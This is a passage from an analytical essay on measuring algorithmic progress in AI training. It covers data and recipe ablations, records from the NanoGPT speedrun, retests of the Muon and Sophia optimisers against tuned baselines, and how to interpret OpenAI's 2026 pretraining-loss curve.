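If the scale-limited model were accurate, the historical rate of progress would be a poor guide to what better algorithms could do on existing chips, because much of that progress depended on having more chips. Cunningham and colleagues write that the MIT results show "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That seems fair if the usual model is that efficiency multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. But the MIT experiments do not show a hard ceiling, and the economists offer the second formula only as an extreme case.

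They give another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year, and so had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a small run. If compute stopped growing, researchers could turn to such methods, as academic groups with few chips already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, in which inventors look for ways to save the resource they are short of. If this explanation is right, progress on fixed hardware could still be fast, but it would come from different algorithms.

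The historical record does not distinguish a real limit from a lack of effort, because compute grew throughout. Evidence would have to come from people who worked hard for a long time on training runs of one fixed, small size.

### Recipes and datasets

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments on training data, which the MIT team had not done. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the design, optimiser and other training settings) and a public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select text that improves a model. Patel and Han then trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 1e19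 FLOP.

The comparison used the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, rather than their loss, because a model tends to predict text better when it resembles the text it trained on. At 1e19 FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes over the same period reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, since adding an effect for the dataset to an effect for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the two factors multiply, the total reduction is about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year.

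The modest figure for recipes is consistent with the MIT results. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the largest single gain came before the period began, and a budget of 1e19 FLOP is too small for the Chinchilla correction to help. That leaves only the smaller inventions, which the MIT team also found to be worth little at this scale.

The ratio of data to recipes could be quite different for a commercial model. Patel and Han point out that a small model benefits greatly from carefully selected training text because it has little capacity, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer has to repeat it many times, which produces a worse model than a larger, less selective dataset would. This matters because leading models now train on up to 100 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends, so that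 developers can get smaller models that are cheaper to run.

Efficiency also doesn't capture everything the recipes contributed. Many of the changes after 2019 let developers train on more chips, with more parameters and longer texts, without the run becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such a change may save no compute on a small model but still be necessary for a large one. The experiment left out synthetic data (text that AI systems generate for training) and everything that happens after pretraining. It supports the claim that data mattered more than recipes only for small models built from public materials, and how far the claim holds for frontier models is unknown.

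### What "algorithmic progress" contains

Byrnes divides algorithmic progress into five parts. He says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model, and he revised his post heavily after criticism, so his numbers are best read as informed guesses.

He thinks changes to the learning algorithm, including its design and optimiser, have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Other work made it practical for models to handle long texts, which he considers important but cannot quantify. Engineers also tune software to particular chips, as with FlashAttention. This can make a careless first version much more efficient, but the gains are limited because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. He treats better data separately. He also separates out changes that gave models new abilities, such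 as RL and the capacity to work with images, and says that efficiency is a poor measure of them.

The breakdown helps explain why the people who train models sometimes report faster progress than outside researchers do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware together gave about a 4-fold gain each year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a laboratory uses its chips at 60% of their capacity, then buys more, and the extra communication between them lowers the figure to 40%. Its engineers bring it back to 60% and count this as a 1.5-fold gain from better software. An outsider sees more chips running at 60%, as before, and attributes the whole improvement to hardware. A forecaster who multiplies the engineers' software gain by the outsider's hardware growth counts the same improvement twice.

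Published figures suggest that engineers have mostly kept utilisation from falling as the number of chips in a training run grew enormously. A commenter collected the utilisation that developers reported for large runs and found about 30% in 2019, 46% in 2022 and between 38% and 55% in 2024, which is less than a twofold gain.

The same commenter thought Byrnes's estimate for the first category was too low, because the MIT team tested only about six inventions and the field has produced more than 40. One of the MIT researchers replied that their study stopped in 2023 and that they considered several of the later methods important. Byrnes raised his estimate for the category from 3–5 times to 10 times.

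Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuning and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the check shows that his account is possible, but many other combinations would fit equally well. It also shows how much the baseline matters, since algorithms in the narrow sense contribute only a factor of 5 to the saving.

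### Whether better data counts as an algorithm

The answer changes the measured rate. Better training data raises benchmark scores a lot but helps only a little on the fixed collections of text that Ho and colleagues used to test models. A loss-based estimate of a factor of 3 per year and a benchmark-based estimate of 6 can therefore both be right, and a forecaster who adds a separate allowance for data to the loss-based estimate is not necessarily double-counting.

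There are good reasons to count better data as algorithmic progress. One commenter observed that a program selects the pages in a modern web dataset, so a better program produces a better dataset. Another pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, generated all its training data by playing against itself, which made the data a product of its algorithm. Data and methods can also depend on each other. A collection of mathematics problems with checkable answers became far more valuable once developers knew how to use it for reinforcement learning.

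The case against counting better data as an algorithmic improvement is strongest for data that people have to produce. AI companies pay human experts to write and grade training examples. Their work makes each chip more productive, but a competitor who learns how the company did it still has to hire experts. A filtering program, by contrast, can be run by anyone who has the code and the raw text. Distillation falls in between, because the method is public but depends on a stronger model that someone has already paid to train.

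To judge what existing hardware can do, it makes sense to count the procedures that select or generate data as algorithms, and to treat the datasets themselves as a resource, like chips. A laboratory with a better dataset has a real gain. Repeating that gain depends on getting more data of the same kind, and there is a limit to how much a laboratory can gain by filtering a fixed supply of web pages.

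Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of gain they are seeing. Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, matched two families of public models from 2023 on a common-sense test while using roughly a tenth of the compute. A commenter offered this comparison as evidence of strong algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, which might explain the difference, though he thought undisclosed training methods were also possible. They could not settle the question, even though DeepMind had published a paper describing the model.

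## The NanoGPT training race

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public race to train a small language model as fast as possible on one fixed machine. Unlike the history of commercial training runs, it shows what better algorithms can do on a constant amount of hardware, because dozens of people have spent over two years improving the same small run. They publish their code, so anyone with the same machine can check a record.

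According to the project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the task is to use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model with 124 million active parameters (those it uses on each token) to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 1 in 27. The target matches the loss reached by Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes and became the first entry.

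### From 45 minutes to 68 seconds

Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the time of every record since January 2025. Together with the first entry and a count that METR made in March 2026, the list gives this history:

| Date | Best time | Speed relative to the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| January 2025 | 214 seconds | 13× |
| Mid-2025 | 178 seconds | 15× |
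| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31× |
| September 2026, before the new record | 67.6 seconds | 40× |
| September 2026, after it | 39.9 seconds | 68× |

Progress nearly stopped in the first half of 2025, with the record close to three minutes. In the comments on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, one participant described an impression that the race had saturated after a 15-fold gain in about eight months. Many small improvements, rather than a single discovery, ended the plateau. The post roughly estimates the time saved by 16 changes. Changes to the model or its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and engineering, such as loading data in the background, saved about 9. The largest individual savings were around 4 seconds each.

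Most improvements were still small. Contestants set 74 records between January 2025 and the September 2026 record. None cut the time by more than 8.1%, and about three-quarters cut it by less than 2%. METR sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by how original their ideas were, and attributed about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain to shallow or moderate changes, such as adjusting settings or adapting known techniques. One 30% speedup came mainly from switching to a newly released software library.

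The yearly rate depends on the starting date. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5 times a year, but the first entry used a model design from 2019, so contestants could draw on seven years of other people's ideas. One of the MIT researchers who worked on the ablation experiments spread the gain over 2019 to 2026 instead and got about 1.6 times a year. He called this suspiciously close to the rate the MIT results imply for training runs of this size between 2012 and 2023, which is almost the same. For 2019 to 2023 alone, the ablations predict a total gain of 2.85 times, while the race implies 6.77. He suspected that his team had missed some inventions, and that some of the race's methods work only on small models or only on this benchmark.

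He also had AI models estimate how many operations each record used. Almost all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Everything else, such as using less precise arithmetic or keeping the chips busier, contributed about a 1.1-fold gain. The first entry already ran on highly optimised software, which left little room for these other improvements. The 2025 estimates are consistent with this, since taking 9 seconds off a 178-second run makes it only 1.05 times as fast.

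The balance may shift as the runs get shorter, because contestants have more reason to work on small delays, such as the time it takes to start a program on the chips, that would be negligible in a commercial run. Saving one second shortens a 45-minute run by 0.04% and a 40-second run by 2.5%.

### The 39.9-second record

In September 2026, a single record credited to a company called Hyperstition cut the training time from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds, making training 1.69 times as fast. At the average pace since January 2025, a gain that large would have taken more than thirty records. The race had once looked saturated and had since advanced in small steps, so extending the trend would not have predicted such a large gain on the same hardware. Although it appears as one step on the leaderboard, the record combined at least half a dozen changes.

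One technique, sampled softmax, skips calculations of little value. A language model normally computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Most of these tokens are unlikely to come next, so sampled softmax scores only the correct token and a sample of the others. This gives a rougher signal for adjusting the model, and the record-setting run used it only early in training.

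The saving is much smaller in large models. In the original design of the smallest GPT-2, the layer that produces the scores has about 39 million of the 124 million parameters, or 31%. If that layer took 31% of the training time, removing all its work would make training 1.45 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. In a model with 100 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 10,000 numbers to represent each token, the same layer would have a billion parameters, or 1% of the total, so sampled softmax could save almost nothing.

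The record also used a table with 84.6 million rows. The program turns the last few tokens into a row number and adds the contents of that row to the model's calculations, which gives the model a large memory for short phrases. If each row has 768 numbers, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the table contains about 65 billion parameters, over 500 times as many as the model. Each token uses only a few rows, so the table adds very few operations or active parameters.

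Such a table is practical partly because the model is so small. At two bytes per number, the table would take up about 130 of the eight chips' 640 gigabytes of memory, and the model leaves most of that memory free. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a table in the same proportion would need over 50 trillion parameters. A developer could give a large model a relatively smaller table, but the record doesn't show how much that would help.

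Other changes saved time without reducing the number of operations. The program did more of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which H100s can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This could be useful at any size on chips that support it. The program also recorded the instructions in a training step, so that the chips could replay them without waiting for an ordinary processor to issue each one. Replaying them helps most when steps are very short.

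Brunborg gives only one time for the whole package, which isn't enough to show how much of the 27.7 seconds is due to each part. Smaller versions of several parts were tested in earlier records.

| Part of the September record | Related earlier change | Time before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Large table for short phrases | A table for pairs of tokens | 104.9 → 99.3 s |
| More 8-bit arithmetic | 8-bit numbers in part of one calculation | 79.7 → 79.2 s |
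| Narrower attention | Narrower attention, with more 8-bit arithmetic | 73.8 → 67.8 s |
| Fewer layers | Removing part of the first layer | 163.9 → 163.0 s |
| Less frequent updates | Updating some parameters every other step, with smaller batches | 148.6 → 146.8 s |

None of these saved more than about 6 seconds. Sampled softmax and the much larger table may therefore account for much of the time saved in September, though the changes could also have saved more together than they would have separately.

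### The claim of 6.7 seconds

On 28 October 2026 Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds, nearly six times as fast again. This is his own figure. His method uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. For each n-gram, a sequence of n tokens, the table lists the tokens that followed it. The model receives the most common of these tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

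The method works because text repeats. The held-out text used to measure the loss includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that also appear one to five times in the lookup corpus. Without hints, a model's loss on passages like these was 3.4 to 4.6, which means it gave the correct token a probability of roughly 1–3%. With hints, the loss was 0.03 to 0.19, and the probability was about 83–97%. Brunborg says most of the gain came from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

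A few good hints can lower the average loss considerably. Suppose a partly trained model has an average loss of 3.6. If hints reduce the loss on one token in ten from 3.6 to 0.1, the average falls to 3.25, which meets the target.

If others can reproduce the result, Brunborg will have found a sixfold gain by the race's measure, on hardware that every contestant already had. It would be much weaker evidence that developers could train a capable model six times as fast. The target of 3.28 was a convenient sign that a model was about as good as the smallest GPT-2, but a model that reaches it by looking up familiar phrases could be considerably worse at anything the table doesn't cover. Whoever runs the model also needs the table. The idea may still be useful beyond the race, because Brunborg points out that models learn poorly from text they have seen only a few times, and a lookup table could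 supply such text directly. Researchers would have to compare models with and without hints on useful tasks to find out.

### Do the gains transfer to larger models?

The race also has a medium contest, for a model of about 350 million parameters. The MIT researcher found very similar gains in the two contests, though they were slightly larger for the smaller model. Most of the progress in the medium contest came almost at once, when contestants brought in methods from the small one, so those methods also worked on a model nearly three times as large. Training curves for a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters showed similar gains.

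This is good evidence that many of the earlier methods transfer over a tenfold range of model size. But he made the comparison when the total gain was only about 30-fold, so it does not cover sampled softmax or the 65-billion-parameter table. He also found no method in the race whose advantage clearly grew with scale the way the transformer's did.

People have used some of the race's methods elsewhere. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy reported that many of the latest improvements to nanochat came from the race's code. Nanochat trains on the same kind of machine for about three hours, which is longer than a run in the race but still small. The best evidence at commercial scale is that the developers of the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted Muon, an optimiser from the race's third record.

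At the chips' top rated speed, a 39.9-second run could use at most about 6e17 FLOP. A run of 1e24 FLOP, enough for a model with 100 billion parameters, is more than a million times larger. Keller Jordan, who founded the race, has said that some of its innovations probably won't scale. Some may depend on settings that suit only one size, such as a particular adjustment to the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters).

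The public history also makes progress look easier than it was, because it contains only the ideas that worked. Contestants can test many ideas that fail because a run takes only a minute or two, but no laboratory could try thousands of versions of its largest training run. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set AI agents to work on the race and released the logs of about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at trying different settings and combining methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

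Competitors also optimize for one loss on one dataset, which encourages changes that help with little else. One record saved a quarter of a second by ruling out impossible combinations of tokens when measuring the loss. This helped the model meet the target without making its training more efficient.

### What Hyperstition published and what it reportedly withheld

Checking a published record costs little. Karpathy's figures for nanochat, $73 for 3.04 hours, work out to about $24 an hour for eight H100s. At that price, the timed part of a 39.9-second run costs about 27 cents. The methods in the September record are already available for a model of this size, and anyone who doubts the gain can test it by running the old and new code on the same machine.

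Hyperstition reportedly also said that it withheld methods that scale to the frontier, meaning to the largest models. The report is second-hand, so the company's exact words and what it meant by "scale" are uncertain. It might have measured a steady gain across several small models and expect the pattern to continue, or it might have tested the methods in a very large run, which would take far more than eight chips. Only a test of that size could show that the methods already work at the frontier.

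The published record makes the claim a little more believable, because its developers found a large gain that other contestants had missed. Some of the published methods suit only small models, which is harder to interpret. A company with valuable methods for large models would have a good reason to keep them secret and publish the rest, but a company with nothing else to publish could have released the same record. A reputation for having better unpublished methods is also commercially useful, whether or not the methods work.

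Forecasters can use the 1.69-fold gain as a measurement on a 124-million-parameter model. They have no basis for estimating the gain from the company's withheld methods until an outside reviewer has inspected runs with and without those methods on several increasingly large models.

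## Optimisers said to halve training time

An optimiser is the part of a training program that uses a model's errors to adjust its parameters. For years most developers of language models have used the same one, AdamW. A better optimiser can usually replace it without changing the data or the chips, so one that halved training time would help almost everyone who trains models. Several research groups claim to have found one. Two of the best known are Muon, which first appeared in the NanoGPT race, and Sophia. Both are public, so other researchers have been able to test the claims.

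Google trained its PaLM model for two months on 6,144 chips at a cost of about $10 million, so halving the training time would have saved a month and about $5 million. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) puts pretraining at over 95% of DeepSeek-V3's training cost. By Amdahl's law, pretraining such a model twice as fast would make the whole training process about 1.9 times as fast.

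### From errors to parameter changes

At each training step, the program runs a batch of text through the model and calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a slight increase in each parameter separately. The simplest optimiser moves every parameter against its gradient, by an amount proportional to the learning rate. This works poorly because the loss is far more sensitive to some parameters than to others, and a learning rate low enough for those parameters barely changes the rest.

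AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter w, one of its gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v), and makes this change:

w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − η × λ × w

η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives most parameters steps of a similar size. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every parameter a little. Developers have to choose η, λ and several other settings. They usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it towards zero. Much of the improvement comes as the learning rate falls, so a model halfway through a long run usually has a higher loss than a model whose run was planned to end at that point.

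### Sophia

*Sophia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) bases its optimiser on curvature, the rate at which a parameter's gradient changes as the parameter moves. Suppose the loss is ½hx², where x is a parameter's distance from its best value and h is the curvature. Dividing the gradient, hx, by h gives x, exactly the distance to move, whether h is large or small.

In real models, calculating curvature takes a lot of computation, the curvature keeps changing, and a negative value would send the parameter the wrong way. Sophia estimates each parameter's curvature only every tenth step, using part of the batch, and keeps a running average of the estimates. It divides the average gradient by this average curvature and caps the result, so a bad estimate cannot move a parameter very far. The extra work makes each step less than 5% slower.

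The Stanford team tested GPT-2 models with 125 million to 770 million parameters and models of another design with 1.5 billion and 6.6 billion. They called Sophia "twice as fast" because a Sophia run of, say, 200,000 steps ended with a loss at least as low as that of an AdamW run of 400,000 steps, with AdamW's settings tuned for the longer run. They did not accept approximate matches because halving the length of an AdamW run raises its final loss only slightly, so AdamW itself could have passed as twice as fast. They estimated that a difference in loss of 0.05 corresponded to a doubling of speed.

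They searched for AdamW's best settings on a 30-million-parameter model and kept most of them for larger models. They tuned the peak learning rate again at 125 and 355 million parameters. Above 355 million, they used roughly the highest rate at which training didn't break down.

### Muon

Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices (tables of numbers). AdamW adjusts each number separately, whereas Muon adjusts a whole matrix at once. A matrix's average gradient combines many directions of change, and a few strong directions usually dominate. Muon gives all the directions roughly equal strength, so the model also learns along the weaker ones.

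In mathematical terms, M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, and Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ. An exact calculation would be slow. Muon instead scales M down to get a matrix X and applies this formula five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each round turns a strength x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵, where a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. After five rounds, strengths of 0.8 and 0.1 become about 1.12 and 0.71, so the stronger direction is 1.6 times as strong as the weaker one instead of eight times. The optimiser then moves the matrix in the opposite direction to the result. AdamW still updates the parameters outside these matrices, as well as the layers that take in tokens and score the next one.

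In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Moonshot AI adapted Muon for large models. They found that the original version lost its advantage when training larger models on more text, partly because some parameters grew too large. They added weight decay, and they rescaled Muon's parameter updates to the typical size of AdamW's so that they could reuse AdamW's settings.

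They then trained models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using about as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and fitted a scaling law for each optimiser. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the FLOP, a gain of 1.9 times. This is a saving in operations rather than time, although the team saw no noticeable delay from Muon on its own cluster. The AdamW baseline was reasonably strong, because they had searched for its best learning rate and batch size at several compute budgets.

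The fitted curves suggest that Muon's advantage shrinks with scale. Loss falls with compute as C^(−0.052) for Muon and C^(−0.054) for AdamW, so each tenfold increase in compute would reduce the advantage by about 8%. Because the exponents are rounded, the reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

Moonshot also used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, and trained an otherwise identical model with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight scored 37.2 on a programming test and the AdamW model scored 29.3. They were almost level on a broad test of knowledge, at 60.4 and 60.2, and the AdamW model scored higher on difficult reasoning tasks, at 45.3 to Moonlight's 43.2. This is decent evidence that Muon works on a larger model, but it doesn't show how much faster Muon trains. The team also made the comparison partway through training, before the learning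 rate had finished falling.

### How a badly tuned baseline creates a doubling

A poorly chosen learning rate for the baseline can by itself make a new optimiser look twice as fast. Suppose a researcher tunes the new optimiser carefully but copies AdamW's learning rate from an older project, where it was too low. The losses in this example are invented, but the example uses the Stanford team's estimate that a 0.05 difference in loss is equivalent to a doubling of speed.

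| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, copied setting | 0.0006 | 100,000 | 3.05 |
| New optimiser | Tuned | 50,000 | 3.05 |
| AdamW, tuned | 0.006 | 50,000 | 3.05 |
| AdamW, tuned | 0.006 | 100,000 | 3.00 |

A researcher who does only the first two runs will report that the new optimiser is twice as fast. The third run shows that it is no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate. A weak baseline also multiplies a real gain. If the new optimiser were 1.1 times as fast as tuned AdamW, the same baseline would make it look 2.2 times as fast.

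The low rate in this example is real. Wen and colleagues traced a peak learning rate of 0.0006 to the recipe OpenAI published with GPT-3 in 2020, which several later optimiser papers reused. Changing only that number made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. In their own experiments, the best rate for AdamW on a model of similar size was 0.008, about thirteen times higher.

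A learning rate that is too high can have the same effect. *AdaMuon*, a 2025 paper on a modified version of Muon, reports an especially large advantage over AdamW on the biggest GPT-2 model, at a learning rate that made AdamW's training unstable. Giving every optimiser identical settings does not make a comparison fair. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, another rival optimiser.

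### Retests with stronger baselines

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) gave each training method 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single chip. They tuned every method, including AdamW, and set the learning rate to finish falling when the time ran out. They trained BERT, with 120 million parameters, and T5, both of which learn by filling in missing text.

Sophia gave no speed-up. After 24 hours of training, T5 scored 39.5 on a test of following instructions with AdamW and 34.1 with Sophia. Sophia trained BERT no faster, even excluding the time spent estimating curvature. Some other methods helped only in short runs. Layer stacking, which trains a shallow model and then copies its layers to make a deeper one, beat the T5 baseline by 38.9 to 34.2 after 6 hours but was slightly behind after 24.

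These results weaken the case for Sophia but do not directly contradict the Stanford result, because BERT and T5 are trained differently from GPT-2. The team also tested only one size of each model, so it could not measure how the gain changes with size.

In AlgoPerf, a competition with a broader range of tasks, entrants try to reach a set result as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, as *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) explains. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that the two winning entries were 28% and 8% faster than their respective baselines. Whether 28% means less time or more speed, it is well short of a doubling. Five different entries were each the best on at least one of the eight main tasks. The organisers concluded that tuning must count as part of the method, with default settings or a search range specified in advance. The competition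 compared different tasks rather than different sizes of one model, so it provides little evidence about the effect of scale.

Wen and colleagues examined the effect of scale in a study that first appeared in 2025. They compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. They tuned each optimiser by changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data. They then re-tuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale, and used a fitted formula to choose settings for the largest models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the formula's settings for AdamW gave a loss within 0.003 of the result from a full search.

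The speed-up is the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a rival optimiser's final loss, divided by the amount the rival used. The best optimisers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 times at 300 to 520 million and about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, the gain no longer showed up in useful tasks, where AdamW averaged 67.15 over ten tests and Muon averaged 66.98. An extrapolation from 16 runs suggested that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

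Sophia had no significant advantage in these tests on models below 500 million parameters. The Stanford team had tuned AdamW's learning rate using a procedure that Wen and colleagues considered largely correct. But the team's training program did not fully shuffle the text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. Even a careful search can therefore produce a weak baseline if another part of the experiment is flawed.

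### Why measurements of Muon disagree

The results for Muon are harder to reconcile, because Moonshot had also tuned AdamW. Its search covered the learning rate and batch size, but Wen and colleagues found that AdamW's best warm-up and weight decay also changed with scale, which may explain the difference. Other groups have reported figures close to each result. *Muon* (2025), a paper on combining the optimiser with newer model designs, found that the optimiser needed 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a gain of 1.1 to 1.2 times.

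The time Muon saves probably depends on batch size too. A larger batch lets more chips work in parallel, but beyond some size the extra text in each step adds little. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* found that Muon's advantage stayed the same or grew as batches got larger. A developer with thousands of chips may therefore save more time with Muon than a small experiment would suggest.

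Small experiments can also exaggerate Muon's overhead. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models. Muon reached a lower loss in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models when they were compared by training time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of that time. Muon's extra work per step doesn't grow with batch size, so it takes a much smaller share of the time in commercial runs, which use larger batches. *Dion* (2025) cites a theoretical estimate of 0.5% for a run like Llama 3 405B's, with 16 million tokens per batch. The actual overhead would be higher, because existing software repeats some of the work on different chips.

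Newer tests on larger models are more favourable to Muon than the extrapolation to 7 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon on two mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. The runs used up to about 5e22 FLOP, roughly eight times the compute of a 7-billion-parameter run with the Chinchilla amount of data. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the ordinary batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. Both results could be right, because these models have a different design from those in the extrapolation.

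A modified Muon may also keep more of its advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again measured a gain of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20–30% for a version that holds the overall size of each matrix fixed. At 8 billion parameters, this version's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. However, both runs used settings chosen by hand, so a weak baseline could explain part of the difference.

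It is also unclear whether Muon's lower pretraining loss still helps after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the work a model is meant to do. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning, and that larger models reached this point with less data per parameter. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found the opposite for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount. When each model was fine-tuned with the optimiser that worked better for it, the one pretrained with Muon scored 33.8 on school mathematics and the one pretrained with AdamW scored 27.8. Leading developers often use far more data per parameter than that, so a reversal at higher ratios would still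 matter to them.

### The developers who adopted Muon

The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 (Moonshot's own model) used Muon, as did those of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). They were paying for very large runs and could have kept AdamW. Their choice is good evidence that Muon works at commercial scale, and suggests they expected a worthwhile gain.

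A developer could reasonably adopt Muon for much less than a twofold gain, so its adoption isn't evidence of one. An optimiser that is 1.1 times as fast saves about 9% of the compute, or $0.9 million on a $10 million run. Muon also uses less memory, because it stores one running average per parameter where AdamW stores two, and it works well with large batches.

Measuring the gain at full scale would require a second complete training run with a well-tuned AdamW, which could cost more than the first. Moonshot's comparison on Moonlight stopped at 1.2 trillion of the model's 5.7 trillion training tokens. Muon already works as an optimiser for large models and probably improves on AdamW, but the claim that it halves the compute rests on experiments with much smaller models and conflicts with some of the most carefully tuned retests.

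## OpenAI's pretraining-loss curve of 2026

The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 come from full-size commercial models, whereas tests of optimisers mostly use small ones. But those tests compare two methods at the same compute, and OpenAI did not say how much compute each of its models took or what had changed in its training methods. The losses fell much faster in 2026 than before. A large advance in algorithms would have that effect, but so would several ordinary causes.

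### Thirteen models and two lines

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported each model's log-perplexity, another name for its pretraining loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that OpenAI kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. These losses are far below the 3.28 of the NanoGPT race partly because code is more predictable than most web text.

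GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, meaning it gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 37%. GPT-4's was about 0.91, or 40%. Nearly three years later, GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's. In 2026 the loss fell below 0.8. OpenAI began to get what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%.

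METR soon analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which plotted the losses of the 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year and the second by about 0.156, which is 7.1 times as steep. The fit excludes one internal OpenAI model.

The first rate is an average over an uneven period. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the loss fell by 0.08 in at most 15 months, more than the first line falls in three years. For most of the rest of the period, the loss barely changed. The 2026 rate is at most about two and a half times the rate from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The sevenfold figure therefore depends heavily on how little OpenAI's base models (models before any later training) improved on this measure between 2023 and 2025. The second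 line also covers only about nine months.

### Converting loss into compute

A scaling law can turn a fall in loss into an equivalent increase in compute. In its simplest form,

L = E + k × C^(−a)

where C is effective compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and k and a come from a fit. If the loss falls from L₁ to L₂, effective compute has grown by a factor of

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/a)

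If a is 0.05, cutting the reducible part of the loss, L − E, by 10% takes (1/0.9)^20, or about 8, times as much compute. If a is 0.15, the same cut takes only about twice as much.

Outsiders don't know the right exponent for OpenAI's code, and Pachocki says the floor, E, is unknown. The table shows how much these unknowns matter for a fall in loss from 0.90, roughly where OpenAI's models were in early 2025, to 0.76.

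| Assumed floor, E | Fall in reducible loss | a = 0.05 | a = 0.10 | a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 29× | 5× | 3× |
| 0.3 | 23% | 200× | 14× | 6× |
| 0.5 | 35% | 5,500× | 74× | 18× |

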